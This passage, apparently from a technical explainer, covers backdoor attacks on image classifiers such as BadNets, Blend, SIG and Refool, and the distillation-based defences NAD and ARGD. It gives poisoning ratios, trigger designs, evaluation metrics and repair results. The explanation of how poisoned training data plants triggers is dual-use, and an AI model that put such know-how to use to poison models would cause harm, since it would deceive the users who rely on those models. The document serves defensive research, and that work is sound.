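# Neural attention distillation and attention-relation distillation for removing backdoors from image classifiers

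## Backdoored models and what the defender has to work with

A backdoor in an image classifier is behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The classifier handles ordinary images correctly, but assigns any image containing a particular pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose, the target label. Neural attention distillation (NAD) is a method for removing a backdoor from a trained model with a small amount of trustworthy data. Li, Lyu and colleagues introduced it in *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), and attention relation graph distillation (ARGD) followed in 2022. In both methods, the defender trains the suspect network to reproduce the internal activity of a partly cleaned copy of itself.

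### How a poisoned training set plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the standard attack. The attacker picks some training images at random, stamps the trigger on copies of them, relabels the copies with the target label and adds them to the training set. The poisoning ratio is the share of the data that the attacker alters. The attacker does not need to change the training procedure.

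Li and colleagues reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, which contains 32×32 colour images in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Their trigger is a 3×3 checkerboard in the bottom right corner, covering nine of an image's 1,024 pixels. They poisoned 10% of the training images, about 5,000, and labelled them all 0. They used WRN-16-1, a small residual network (a convolutional network with shortcut connections around its blocks). The trained network put all triggered test images into class 0 and still classified 85.65% of clean test images correctly.

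The network learns the checkerboard because it is the only feature that predicts the false labels. The poisoned images show objects from many classes, but every image with the checkerboard is labeled 0. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, likewise note that when two images of the same kind of object have different labels, only the pattern distinguishes them. Training therefore produces a checkerboard detector alongside the detectors for real objects. Gu and colleagues found such detectors in their own networks. In a handwritten-digit classifier, some first-layer filters appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. In a traffic-sign network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present.

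Testing the model on clean images does not reveal the backdoor, because none of them contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues tested 90 versions of the digit attack and found that the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and in some versions it was lower. The backdoored networks assigned triggered digits to the attacker's chosen class more than 99.9% of the time. The attack also worked on a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, which their traffic-sign network classified as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

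### The defender's position

According to Gu and colleagues, a user can end up with a backdoored model by paying an outside party to do the training, or by downloading a pre-trained model from a public repository and adapting it. In either case, the user can measure accuracy on held-out images and reject a model that falls short, but a competent attacker will have made sure the model passes this check.

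NAD is applied after that check. The defender has a trained model that may contain a backdoor and a small clean set, usually 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender does not know the trigger or the target label and has no poisoned images to study. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) list only two inputs for NAD, the backdoored model and a subset of benign data.

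A defender who received only the model is in a weaker position than someone who still has the original training set and can search it for poisoned images. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 in which they had poisoned 100. Among the roughly 300 images that fitted their labels worst, about 20 were poisoned, and many of them were plainly mislabelled. Training a replacement model from scratch is also unattractive, because 2,500 images are too few for a good classifier.

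The defender's remaining option is to change the model itself. The obvious way is plain fine-tuning, which means training further on the clean set with the usual classification loss. But the loss on clean images doesn't directly penalize the response to the checkerboard. Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive clean retraining. They took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its final, fully connected layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on the same signs with the trigger, and the neurons that had responded to the trigger still did. The retraining left the convolutional layers unchanged, which made it easier for the backdoor to survive, but the result suggests that a repair should reach the intermediate layers, where NAD acts.

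### The six attacks in the original experiments

Li and colleagues tested NAD against six attacks, which differ in the trigger and in whether the attacker falsifies labels:

- **BadNets** stamps a small fixed pattern in a corner and relabels the image.
- **Trojan** derives its trigger from a trained network by reverse engineering and then fine-tunes some layers to respond to it, as Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, summarise the method.
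- **Blend**, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a pattern faintly into the image and requires no knowledge of the victim's model.
- **Clean-Label**, from Turner and colleagues, uses only images that really belong to the target class, distorts them slightly and adds a corner pattern.
- **SIG**, from Barni and colleagues, adds faint sinusoidal stripes to images of the target class.
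- **Refool**, from Liu and colleagues, overlays target-class images with reflections of the kind that a window pane produces, and varies the reflection from image to image.

Clean-Label, SIG and Refool leave all labels correct, so a human inspector would see nothing wrong with the labels. These attacks are also harder to plant. When Turner and colleagues only stamped the usual corner pattern on correctly labelled images, the attack worked more than half the time for just one of the classes, even at 25% poisoning. The network could already classify those images by their content, so training did little to make it learn the pattern. Distorting the images makes their content harder to use, so the network relies more on the pattern. Barni and colleagues do not distort the images and instead poison a larger share of the target class.

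The NAD experiments used GTSRB, a set of 43 classes of German traffic signs, for the Refool attack and CIFAR-10 for the other attacks. ASR is the attack success rate and ACC is the accuracy on clean images, both measured before any repair.

| Attack | Area of the trigger | Labels | Poisoning ratio | ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3×3 | falsified | 10% | 100% | 85.65% |
| Trojan | 3×3 | falsified | 5% | 100% | 81.24% |
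| Blend | full image | falsified | 10% | 99.97% | 84.95% |
| Clean-Label | 3×3, plus distortion | correct | 8% | 99.21% | 82.43% |
| SIG | full image | correct | 8% | 99.91% | 84.36% |
| Refool | full image | correct | 8% | 95.16% | 82.38% |

The poisoning rates in the table are high. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned samples in a face-recognition training set of roughly 600,000 to exceed a 90% attack success rate. Removing the backdoors in the table therefore shows that a method works on strong, thoroughly learned backdoors, but it doesn't show whether lightly poisoned models are easier or harder to repair.

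### Measuring a repair

Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target label, and a defender wants it low. Turner and colleagues count only images whose true class is not the target label when they measure ASR. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images belong to class 0, so if class 0 were the target and these images were counted, a model with no backdoor would show an ASR of nearly 10%.

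Even with that condition, a clean model's ASR is not zero, because the model misclassifies some images as the target label. A model with 81% accuracy whose errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes would assign about 2% of the images from other classes to class 0. This is a rough floor for judging the BadNets result. Li and colleagues report that, with 5% clean data, NAD reduced ASR from 100% to 4.77%, while ACC fell from 85.65% to 81.17%.

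The defense effectiveness rate (DER), as Wu and colleagues use it, combines the two changes into a single score:

DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1) / 2

ΔASR is the fall in ASR after the repair, and ΔACC is the fall in ACC, both as fractions. For NAD on BadNets, ΔASR is 1 − 0.0477 = 0.9523 and ΔACC is 0.8565 − 0.8117 = 0.0448. The score is (0.9523 − 0.0448 + 1) / 2, or about 0.954.

A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5, so the useful range runs from 0.5 to 1. A point of lost accuracy lowers the score exactly as much as a point of remaining attack success, though a given defender may care more about one than the other. Dividing by two also halves differences, so cutting ASR from 17% to 5% at constant accuracy adds only 0.06. Small gaps between methods mean little, since an appendix to the NAD paper gives an ASR of 3.81% and an accuracy of 81.85% for what appears to be the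 same BadNets experiment, which would make the DER 0.962.

Robust accuracy (R-Acc) is the share of triggered images that receive their true label. It shows whether images that no longer go to the target label are classified correctly, which ASR and DER do not measure. A triggered image cannot receive both its true label and the target label, so ASR and R-Acc add up to at most 1, and the remainder is the share assigned to some other wrong class. If a repair leaves an ASR of 5% and an R-Acc of 40%, the attacker can rarely force the target label, but the model still misclassifies 60% of triggered images. These errors can be almost as harmful, as when the model reads a stop sign as a warning sign instead of a speed limit sign. Gu and colleagues count causing such errors as an attack too, an untargeted one that aims only to make the classifier fail when the trigger is present.

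A model with a low ASR and a low R-Acc is only partly repaired, because it still misclassifies many triggered images. In a good repair, R-Acc rises by about as much as ASR falls and ends up close to the model's accuracy on clean images. Wu and colleagues found that, across the defences they tested, the shortfall in R-Acc was smallest on CIFAR-10 and grew with the number of classes in the dataset. The original NAD experiments report only ASR and ACC, so the 4.77% ASR shows that the checkerboard now sends few images to class 0, but not how many of the triggered images the model classified correctly.

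Of the four measures, all except ACC require triggered test images. Researchers have these images because they planted the backdoor themselves. The defender described above does not, and can observe only how much the repair reduces clean accuracy.

### Knowledge distillation and attention transfer

NAD adapts knowledge distillation, in which a large trained network, the teacher, guides the training of a smaller one, the student. The student usually learns to match the teacher's probabilities over all the classes as well as the correct labels. The original purpose was to compress models, since the student keeps much of the teacher's accuracy but takes less computation to run.

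Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, also had the student match the teacher's internal attention. Attention here means pooled activations, which are much simpler than the self-attention used in transformers. A layer of a convolutional network outputs a stack of grids, one for each channel, and each grid records how strongly one learned feature responds at each position in the image. To make an attention map, one takes the absolute values of the activations, usually squares them, and adds them up over the channels at each position. The result is a single grid with high values where the layer as a whole responded strongly. The method assumes that these positions matter most to the classification, and Zagoruyko and Komodakis offer some support for this. In a face-recognition network, the middle layers gave high values around the eyes, nose and lips, and the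 top layers over the whole face.

Matching these maps lowered the error of small students. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-16-1 student had an error of 8.77% when trained alone and 7.93% when trained to match the maps of a wider teacher (which had an error of 6.31%). Ordinary distillation did better, at 7.41%, while matching the full activations, without pooling, reduced the error only to 8.51%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, map matching cut the error of an 18-layer student from 30.4% to 29.3%, and Zagoruyko and Komodakis could not get ordinary distillation to help.

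These gains came from teachers that were better classifiers than their students, but the teacher in standard NAD has the same architecture as the student and is, if anything, slightly less accurate on clean images. Its only advantage is that it responds less strongly to the trigger. NAD uses attention maps because a backdoor is visible in them. Li and colleagues found that, on a BadNets image, the backdoored network's maps concentrated on the corner with the checkerboard at all three depths they examined.

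The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on the clean set with the ordinary classification loss, then freezes this copy as the teacher. The original backdoored network becomes the student and trains on the same clean images. Its loss is the classification loss plus a penalty for differences between its attention maps and the teacher's. After a few passes over the clean set, the defender discards the teacher and keeps the student.

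## Making the teacher from a small clean set

To make the teacher, the defender applies plain fine-tuning to a copy of the suspect network, updating all of its layers. Li and colleagues ran this step for 10 epochs, meaning ten passes over the clean images, with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch. Their settings were:

- batches of 64 images;
- a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold after every two epochs;
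- momentum of 0.9, which carries most of each adjustment over into the next, and weight decay of 0.0001, which slowly shrinks the weights;
- random crops after adding a 4-pixel border, random horizontal flips, and Cutout, which blanks out a random 9×9 square.

With 2,500 clean images, each epoch has about 40 weight updates, and the whole run has about 400. The learning rate in the last two epochs is 0.00001, so nearly all of the change to the weights happens in the first few epochs.

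The random alterations to the images may help remove the backdoor. Li and colleagues suggest that the black borders left by cropping resemble the BadNets checkerboard, so the network trains on something like the trigger paired with correct labels. When they used only Cutout, with smaller squares, the ASR was 99.95% for SIG and 91.86% for Refool, compared with 9.18% and 14.38% after fine-tuning with the full set of alterations. A defender who skips the crops and flips could therefore end up with a much worse teacher.

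### The learning rate

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) compared NAD with their own defence and found that NAD's teacher step was sensitive to the learning rate. They used a 5% clean set and tried starting rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They used ResNet-18, a larger residual network than WRN-16-1, on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, and DenseNet-121 on a subset of the VGGFace2 face photographs. The table gives the fine-tuned copy's ACC and ASR, in per cent, for some of the attacks.

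| Attack and data | Rate 0.1: ACC / ASR | Rate 0.01: ACC / ASR | Rate 0.001: ACC / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 32.64 / 5.12 | 90.70 / 15.66 | 94.91 / 100 |
| Blend, CIFAR-10 | 38.24 / 1.43 | 89.77 / 11.32 | 93.25 / 96.79 |
| Clean-Label, CIFAR-10 | 31.12 / 0 | 93.07 / 99.67 | 95.03 / 100 |
| BadNets, ImageNet subset | 62.73 / 1.09 | 80.37 / 43.90 | 81.47 / 86.79 |
| Blend, ImageNet subset | 56.72 / 0.95 | 80.28 / 95.82 | 80.85 / 99.12 |
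| Blend, VGGFace2 subset | 91.39 / 99.96 | 92.95 / 99.96 | 92.91 / 99.96 |

On CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.1 ruined the classifier and 0.001 barely weakened the backdoor. Huang and colleagues kept 0.01 because it preserved most of the accuracy while lowering ASR for at least some attacks. The choice is less clear on the ImageNet subset, where 0.1 gave the better teacher, judged by the gap between ACC and ASR after the repair was finished.

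A defender testing on clean images would notice an accuracy of 33%, but not the failure at the lowest rate, where the copy has excellent accuracy and an intact backdoor. This suggests raising the rate until clean accuracy starts to fall, although the VGGFace2 row shows that even a rate of 0.1 can leave the backdoor in place. The published rate also doesn't carry over between architectures. Li and colleagues started at 0.1 with WRN-16-1, and their fine-tuned BadNets network kept an accuracy of 81.22%.

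### Why a partly cleaned teacher can help

Most teachers made this way still have a working backdoor. Li and colleagues report plain fine-tuning as a separate defence with the same settings, so its results should be close to the teachers' results. The fine-tuned networks had an ASR of 17.18% for BadNets, 71.76% for Trojan and 75.08% for Clean-Label, and averaged 37.36% over the six attacks. The students averaged 7.22%, so they were typically cleaner than their teachers.

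Huang and colleagues report more extreme results. For the Clean-Label attack on CIFAR-10, their teacher classified 99.67% of triggered images as the target label. The student trained from it did so for 3.95%, with an accuracy of 93.04%. For Blend on the ImageNet subset, a teacher with an ASR of 95.82% produced a student with an ASR of 8.15%, though accuracy fell from 82.07% to 70.88%.

Li and colleagues offer a three-part explanation. First, distillation uses only clean images, which rarely activate the backdoor neurons in the fine-tuned teacher. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's attention maps for these images and is not trained on the teacher's response to the trigger. Second, fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger and strengthened its response to ordinary features. The paper illustrates this with the activations for one BadNets image. Third,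 the attention maps sum squared activations over all channels, which Li and colleagues think lets the student build on the cleaning already done in the teacher.

The first part seems true almost by construction. It explains why the student need not inherit the teacher's remaining backdoor, but not why the student loses its own. The other two parts are meant to explain that, but they fit Huang and colleagues' Clean-Label result poorly, because fine-tuning had hardly lowered that teacher's ASR. Fine-tuning may still have weakened the trigger's effect inside the network without changing the final predictions, which are all that ASR measures. If it didn't, distillation must account for nearly all of the backdoor's removal. These results also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Huang and colleagues chose β, the weight of the attention loss, separately for each attack, taking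 the ASR into account.

### Other networks in the two roles

Li and colleagues tested four combinations of networks on CIFAR-10 to see how much the choice matters. They trained the network in the last row from scratch, using only the 5% clean set.

| Teacher | Student | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| backdoored | fine-tuned | ASR falls slightly |
| fine-tuned | backdoored | ASR falls sharply (standard NAD) |
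| fine-tuned | fine-tuned | ASR falls sharply |
| trained from scratch | backdoored | average ASR falls by more than 80%, with a large loss of ACC |

The backdoored teacher serves as a control. Its student also went through extra training with an attention penalty, but this achieved little, so it matters which teacher's attention maps the student copies.

The result with two fine-tuned networks is strange. If both roles went to the same fine-tuned network, as the description suggests, the two sets of maps were identical at the start and the student had nothing cleaner to copy. Additional training alone doesn't obviously explain the result either, because Li and colleagues found that repeated fine-tuning did no better than a single round on BadNets. Perhaps the penalty keeps the maps for ordinary images from changing much while the classification loss changes other things, but no experiment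 in the paper isolates this effect.

A teacher trained from scratch on clean images has no backdoor. It worked better than the fine-tuned teacher against Trojan, one of the two attacks that fine-tuning handled worst. But it has low accuracy, and the student learns some of its poor features.

Li and colleagues measured this drawback with five teachers of different shapes, all trained from scratch on 5% of CIFAR-10. The student was always a WRN-16-1 network backdoored with BadNets. In these network names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is a multiplier for the number of channels. The teacher can have more channels than the student because pooling over the channels leaves a map of the same height and width.

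| Teacher | Teacher ACC | Student ASR | Student ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-10-2 | 63.78% | 4.68% | 78.36% |
| WRN-16-1 | 61.21% | 4.55% | 74.53% |
| WRN-16-2 | 64.25% | 3.04% | 78.68% |
| WRN-40-1 | 63.35% | 2.95% | 78.87% |
| WRN-40-2 | 64.53% | 3.74% | 79.07% |

All five removed the backdoor about as well as, or slightly better than, the fine-tuned teacher, whose student had an ASR of 4.77%. For BadNets, then, having a teacher that never learned the trigger brought little benefit. Accuracy was also 2 to 7 points lower than the 81.17% scored by the fine-tuned teacher's student.

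The students still lost little accuracy considering how weak their teachers were. The teachers were 17 to 20 points less accurate than the fine-tuned BadNets network, and their students beat them by 13 to 16 points. The student starts with the features it learned from the full training set and trains on the true labels as well as the attention maps, which presumably limits how much a weak teacher hurts it. The best and worst teachers produced the best and worst students, but the three in between do not follow the same order, and the experiment covers only one attack.

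More clean data narrows the gap but does not close it. With 20% of CIFAR-10, the from-scratch teacher gave an ASR 0.15 points lower and an accuracy 2.5 points lower than the fine-tuned teacher did. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a copy is still the better option.

### How many clean images are enough

NAD works much better with a larger clean set. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the average ASR over the six attacks from 99.04% to 35.93% with 1% of the training data, while lowering accuracy by 4.69 points. With 5%, the ASR fell to 7.22% and accuracy dropped by 2.66 points. With 20%, the ASR was close to zero. Plain fine-tuning also improved considerably at 20%, but its ASR was still about 10 points higher than NAD's.

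For CIFAR-10, these sets contain 500, 2,500 and 10,000 images. A smaller set also means less training if the number of epochs stays the same. Ten epochs over 500 images in batches of 64 give about 80 weight updates, only about 16 of them at the initial learning rate. Too little training may therefore explain part of the poor result at 1%. A defender with few images could try more epochs, but would risk overfitting. The 1% figure is also in dispute. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, ran NAD on ResNet-18 with 1% of the test images and got an ASR below 12% for four of the five attacks that both papers cover on CIFAR-10.

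*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (2024) points out that giving the clean set's size as a percentage of the training set can mislead when datasets differ in size, and that even 1% of a large training set may be more than a defender can obtain. Its experiments, which include NAD, instead use 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. The usual 5% of CIFAR-10 is 250 images per class, more than the largest of these.

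Some recent methods need far less clean data. Yang and colleagues report that their defence, which identifies the target class and then lowers the network's scores for it, works with 0.1% clean data. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) is closer to NAD because it also uses a briefly fine-tuned copy of the suspect model, which here takes both images and text. Fine-tuning updates the copy's weights only 8 times, on a total of 64 clean samples. The method then uses the copy as a reference to find the directions in the weights that the backdoor has taken over, and removes them.

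Plain fine-tuning did badly in the same experiments. On one model, it left the ASR above 83% for five of the six attacks. On another, it removed the Blend backdoor, but the score on clean inputs dropped from 83.56 to 8.66. So, as in NAD, a fine-tuned copy can be useful as a reference even where fine-tuning is a poor repair. However, the method in these experiments compares weights instead of attention maps, and the models are very different from image classifiers.

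### Where the clean images come from

The clean set in the original NAD experiments was a subset of the training data, so the suspect network had already seen those images. A defender who downloads a model will usually have to collect new ones. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared clean sets from several sources, always at 5% of the size of the training data. They tested seven defences, including NAD and plain fine-tuning. The results for plain fine-tuning are the most relevant here, since that is how the defender makes the teacher. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, with a variant of ResNet-18, they were:

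| Clean set | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| held back from the original dataset | 88.72% | 1.90% |
| original images with altered brightness | 88.23% | 1.57% |
| images from a generative model | 86.19% | 3.23% |
| similar images from ImageNet | 76.42% | 1.67% |

The outside images removed the backdoor as well as the others did, but left accuracy 12 points lower than the held-back images did. A teacher made from them would have the same defect as one trained from scratch, and its student would probably lose accuracy too.

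Wei and colleagues found that images from the training set preserved accuracy best under every defence, but plain fine-tuning on them was less effective at removing the Blend backdoor than fine-tuning on unfamiliar images. They suggest that unfamiliar images push the weights further from their backdoored starting point. If so, the clean set that Li and colleagues used helped preserve accuracy but may have made backdoors harder to remove.

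Wei and colleagues also propose a way to make outside images more usable. Before fine-tuning, the defender adjusts each image slightly so that the suspect network classifies it correctly with more confidence, which moves the image closer to the network's training data. With plain fine-tuning on the ImageNet images, this raised accuracy from 76.42% to 85.06% and lowered the ASR from 1.67% to 1.14%. Because the adjustments rely on a backdoored network, they could recreate the trigger. The method limits how far any pixel can move, and Wei and colleagues report that the adjusted images do not resemble poisoned ones.

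A clean set that contains poisoned images is a more serious problem. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested two other removal methods on a traffic-sign network with a BadNets backdoor, giving each method 1,000 supposedly clean images. One method reduced the ASR from 97.4% to 12.58% when the set was clean, but only to 81.82% when 8 images were poisoned. The other left an ASR of 18.83% with a clean set and 62.67% with 30 poisoned images.

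They did not test NAD, but there is little reason to expect it to do better. Both of those methods stamp artificial triggers on some clean images and train the network to ignore them, which partly offsets the poisoned images. NAD has no such step, and its teacher and student would both train on the attacker's examples. Even a teacher without a backdoor would not be enough to protect the student. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) used a clean teacher and still planted a backdoor in the student by poisoning only the images used for distillation.

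Checking images by eye helps only against some attacks. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting false labels, though they still missed some. People did little better than chance when the attacker had altered the images but left the labels correct, as in Clean-Label and SIG. Zeng and colleagues' automated filter picked out subsets with no poisoned images under a wide range of attacks.

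Such filters need the original training data, but a defender who has it can filter it instead of using a trusted clean set. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) extracts a clean subset from poisoned training data and runs existing defences on it. The defences did about as well with a subset extracted from 10% of the poisoned data as with a 5% clean set, and the number of successful repairs was 50% higher when the subset was extracted from all of the poisoned data.

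## Aligning the student's attention maps with the teacher's

The defender freezes the teacher and trains the student on the same clean images, with the same optimiser settings and random alterations. The only difference is that the loss now includes the attention penalty, which Li and colleagues adapted from the attention transfer loss of Zagoruyko and Komodakis. According to *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025), NAD was the first method to use knowledge distillation against backdoors.

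### One training step

WRN-16-1 has three residual groups, and NAD takes an attention map after each of them. On CIFAR-10 the groups output 16 channels of 32×32 values, 32 channels of 16×16 and 64 channels of 8×8. For each batch of 64 clean images, a training step runs as follows:

1. Both networks process the same images, with the same random crops and flips.
2. After each residual group, an attention operator pools each network's activations into one map per image.
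3. Each map is flattened into a list of numbers and divided by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
4. The distance between the teacher's and the student's normalised maps gives a penalty for each group.
5. The three penalties are added, multiplied by β and added to the student's classification loss, and the total is averaged over the batch.
6. The optimiser changes the student's weights to lower this total. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

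Write Fᵢ for the grid of activations in channel i. The operator that Li and colleagues used in their main experiments is the squared sum:

A(F) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²

The sum runs over the channels at each position, so the map keeps the layer's height and width. More generally, the exponent is p, and a larger p gives more weight to the strongest responses. Li and colleagues also tried dividing the sum by the number of channels, which should make no difference because step 3 cancels any constant factor.

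With T for the teacher and S for the student, the penalty for one group is

D = ‖ A(F_T) / ‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S) / ‖A(F_S)‖ ‖

where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm. The total loss for one image is

L = cross-entropy + β (D₁ + D₂ + D₃)

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, which is low when the student assigns a high probability to the true label. When β is zero, the formula reduces to plain fine-tuning. The formula does not include the teacher's class predictions.

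Implementations vary in how they weight the groups. The NAD module in the BackdoorBench software, *defense.nad*, takes a separate β for each of three layers and lets the user set p.

Li and colleagues report β values of 10,000 and 20,000 for one set of experiments, which look far too large for the formula above. Even if the teacher's and student's maps are already very similar, with a cosine of 0.99 between them, their distance is about 0.14, and a β of 10,000 turns it into a penalty of about 1,400. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so the labels would hardly affect training.

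The likely explanation is that the software averages squared differences over the positions in the map. For an 8×8 map, the same pair would then contribute 0.02/64, or about 0.0003, and the weighted penalty would be about 3. Zagoruyko and Komodakis scaled β itself in a similar way, dividing 1,000 by the number of map elements and the batch size to get weights of around 0.1. A defender who copies a published β therefore needs to know how the code scales the penalty.

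### A map worked by hand

The table gives an example for a layer with two channels and a 2×2 grid. It lists both networks' activations for one clean image, the squared-sum maps and the normalised maps.

| Position | Teacher's channels | Teacher's map | Normalised | Student's channels | Student's map | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 1, 2 | 5 | 0.737 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.183 |
| top right | 2, 0 | 4 | 0.590 | 2, 0 | 4 | 0.365 |
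| bottom left | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.147 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom right | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.295 | 1, 3 | 10 | 0.913 |

The teacher's map has a norm of √(25 + 16 + 1 + 4) = √46, about 6.78. The student's has a norm of √(4 + 16 + 0 + 100) = √120, about 10.95. Subtracting the student's normalised map from the teacher's gives differences of 0.555, 0.225, 0.147 and −0.618. Their squares add up to 0.762, and the square root of that sum, about 0.873, is the penalty D for this layer.

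Half of the 0.762 distance comes from the bottom right position, where the student's second channel responds strongly and the teacher's does not. Squaring makes a single strong response count for more, so with p = 1 the same activations would give a distance of only 0.518.

There is a shorter way to get the same number. For two vectors u and v of length 1, the squared distance is u·u + v·v − 2u·v, which equals 2 − 2cos, where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. So

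D = √(2 − 2cos)

Here the cosine is (5×2 + 4×4 + 1×0 + 2×10) / (√46 × √120), or 0.619, and √(2 − 1.238) is again 0.873. Attention maps have no negative entries, so the cosine is at least 0 and D is at most √2, about 1.414. A layer reaches that limit only if no position is active in both maps. Before weighting, the three groups together contribute at most 3√2, about 4.24.

Normalisation removes any difference in overall strength between the maps. If every activation in the student doubled, its map would be four times as large, but D would not change. Without normalisation, the distance between the two raw maps would be √74, about 8.60. Scaling the student's whole map down to 38% of its size would reduce that distance to 5.33 without correcting the pattern. Zagoruyko and Komodakis stress that normalisation is important for training the student, and Li and colleagues repeat the point.

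NAD compares the student's and teacher's attention maps only on clean images, which don't contain the checkerboard trigger that BadNets would place in the bottom right corner. The penalty in the example therefore doesn't act directly on the student's response to the trigger. It can correct that response only if the response also affects the maps for clean images, or if correcting other features happens to disturb it.

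### NAD's results in the original experiments

The table shows the WRN-16-1 networks after NAD with 5% clean data. DER was calculated from the published figures. The Refool network is for GTSRB and the other five are for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ASR after NAD | ACC after NAD | Fall in ACC (points) | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.77% | 81.17% | 4.48 | 0.954 |
| Trojan | 19.63% | 79.16% | 2.08 | 0.891 |
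| Blend | 4.04% | 81.68% | 3.27 | 0.963 |
| Clean-Label | 9.18% | 80.34% | 2.09 | 0.940 |
| SIG | 2.52% | 81.95% | 2.41 | 0.975 |
| Refool | 3.18% | 80.73% | 1.65 | 0.952 |
| Average | 7.22% | 80.83% | 2.66 | 0.946 |

Before the repair, ASR averaged 99.04% and ACC averaged 83.50%. The repair greatly reduces ASR with a modest loss of accuracy, for triggers as different as a corner patch and a reflection across the whole image.

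Trojan is the clear exception, since about one triggered image in five still goes to the target label. The trigger in that attack comes from the network's own last fully connected layer, so it may act through neurons that the network also uses for ordinary images, and fine-tuning the teacher would probably preserve those neurons. This explanation fits the earlier result that a teacher trained from scratch did better against Trojan than the fine-tuned one, but Li and colleagues don't test it.

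A poor teacher still seems to leave its student worse off, even though students end up much cleaner than their teachers. Clean-Label and Trojan, the two backdoors that plain fine-tuning left most intact, also have the highest ASR after NAD. SIG and Refool were the easiest to remove with either method.

After repair, the ASRs for SIG on CIFAR-10 (2.52%) and Refool on GTSRB (3.18%) are similar, but a clean model's ASR differs between the two datasets. It is about 2% on CIFAR-10, close to the SIG result. On GTSRB it would be below 0.5% if errors were spread evenly over the 42 wrong classes, and the Refool result is several times higher. By this measure, the SIG repair is nearly complete, while the Refool repair is further from complete.

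Li and colleagues also tested NAD on two modified forms of BadNets. In the all-target version, the attacker wants the model to classify a triggered image of class 3 as class 4, an image of class 4 as class 5, and so on, rather than assign every triggered image the same label. This backdoor was harder to plant, with an ASR of 79% before any repair. NAD lowered the ASR to 9.7%.

The other variation moves the checkerboard to the centre of the image, where most CIFAR-10 objects are. The network's response to the trigger then overlaps with positions that are already active, which might make it harder to correct by matching maps. Li and colleagues tested the trigger at 20%, 50%, 80% and full strength, and NAD reduced the ASR to between 3.98% and 5.83% at every strength. Plain fine-tuning left it at 90.77% at full strength.

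In the experiment described as an adaptive attack, the attacker only moves the trigger to the center of the image and makes it fainter, and does not train the network to withstand distillation. NAD still removed the backdoor, even though the center is not an unusual part of the image. This counts against the simple explanation that NAD works by shifting the network's response away from an unusual part of the image.

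### How far to trust the figures

The paper gives two different results for Blend as well as for BadNets. The appendix with the lower BadNets ASR of 3.81% gives an ASR of 3.04% for Blend, while the main results give 4.04%. Blend's accuracy is 81.68% in both places, so the discrepancy may be a typo. For BadNets the accuracy also differs, which looks more like a second run. The appendix gives an average ASR of 7.22%, which matches the main results, but its own six figures average 6.89%, so the main results are the better ones to cite.

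None of this changes the conclusion that NAD removed most of these backdoors. It matters more for comparisons between methods that differ by only a percentage point or two, because Li and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. Zagoruyko and Komodakis, by contrast, reported the median of five runs with different random seeds for their main CIFAR-10 comparisons.

Summing over the channels and averaging over them should produce identical losses after normalisation, as explained above, yet on BadNets the two versions finished at ASRs of 6.89% and 12.28% with p = 1, and 4.21% and 4.60% with p = 2. Unless the code treats them differently in a way the paper doesn't mention, these are repeat runs of the same method, and its ASR can vary by more than five points by chance.

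In the tests with the central trigger, the ASR after plain fine-tuning also jumped oddly, from 12.65% at 80% of the trigger's full strength to 90.77% at full strength. Li and colleagues suggest that clean images do not easily overwrite a backdoor in the central region, but that would apply at both strengths and so doesn't explain the jump. Some of the difference is probably due to chance in a single run.

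For the published results, Li and colleagues also chose β separately for each attack. A defender who does not know the attack cannot do this, so the table shows NAD under favourable conditions.

### Matching raw activations instead of maps

Pooling reduces the 4,096 numbers that the last group of WRN-16-1 outputs for each CIFAR-10 image to an attention map of 64. Across all three groups, it reduces 28,672 numbers to 1,344. One might expect a student that copies the full outputs to be at least as free of the backdoor as one that copies only the maps.

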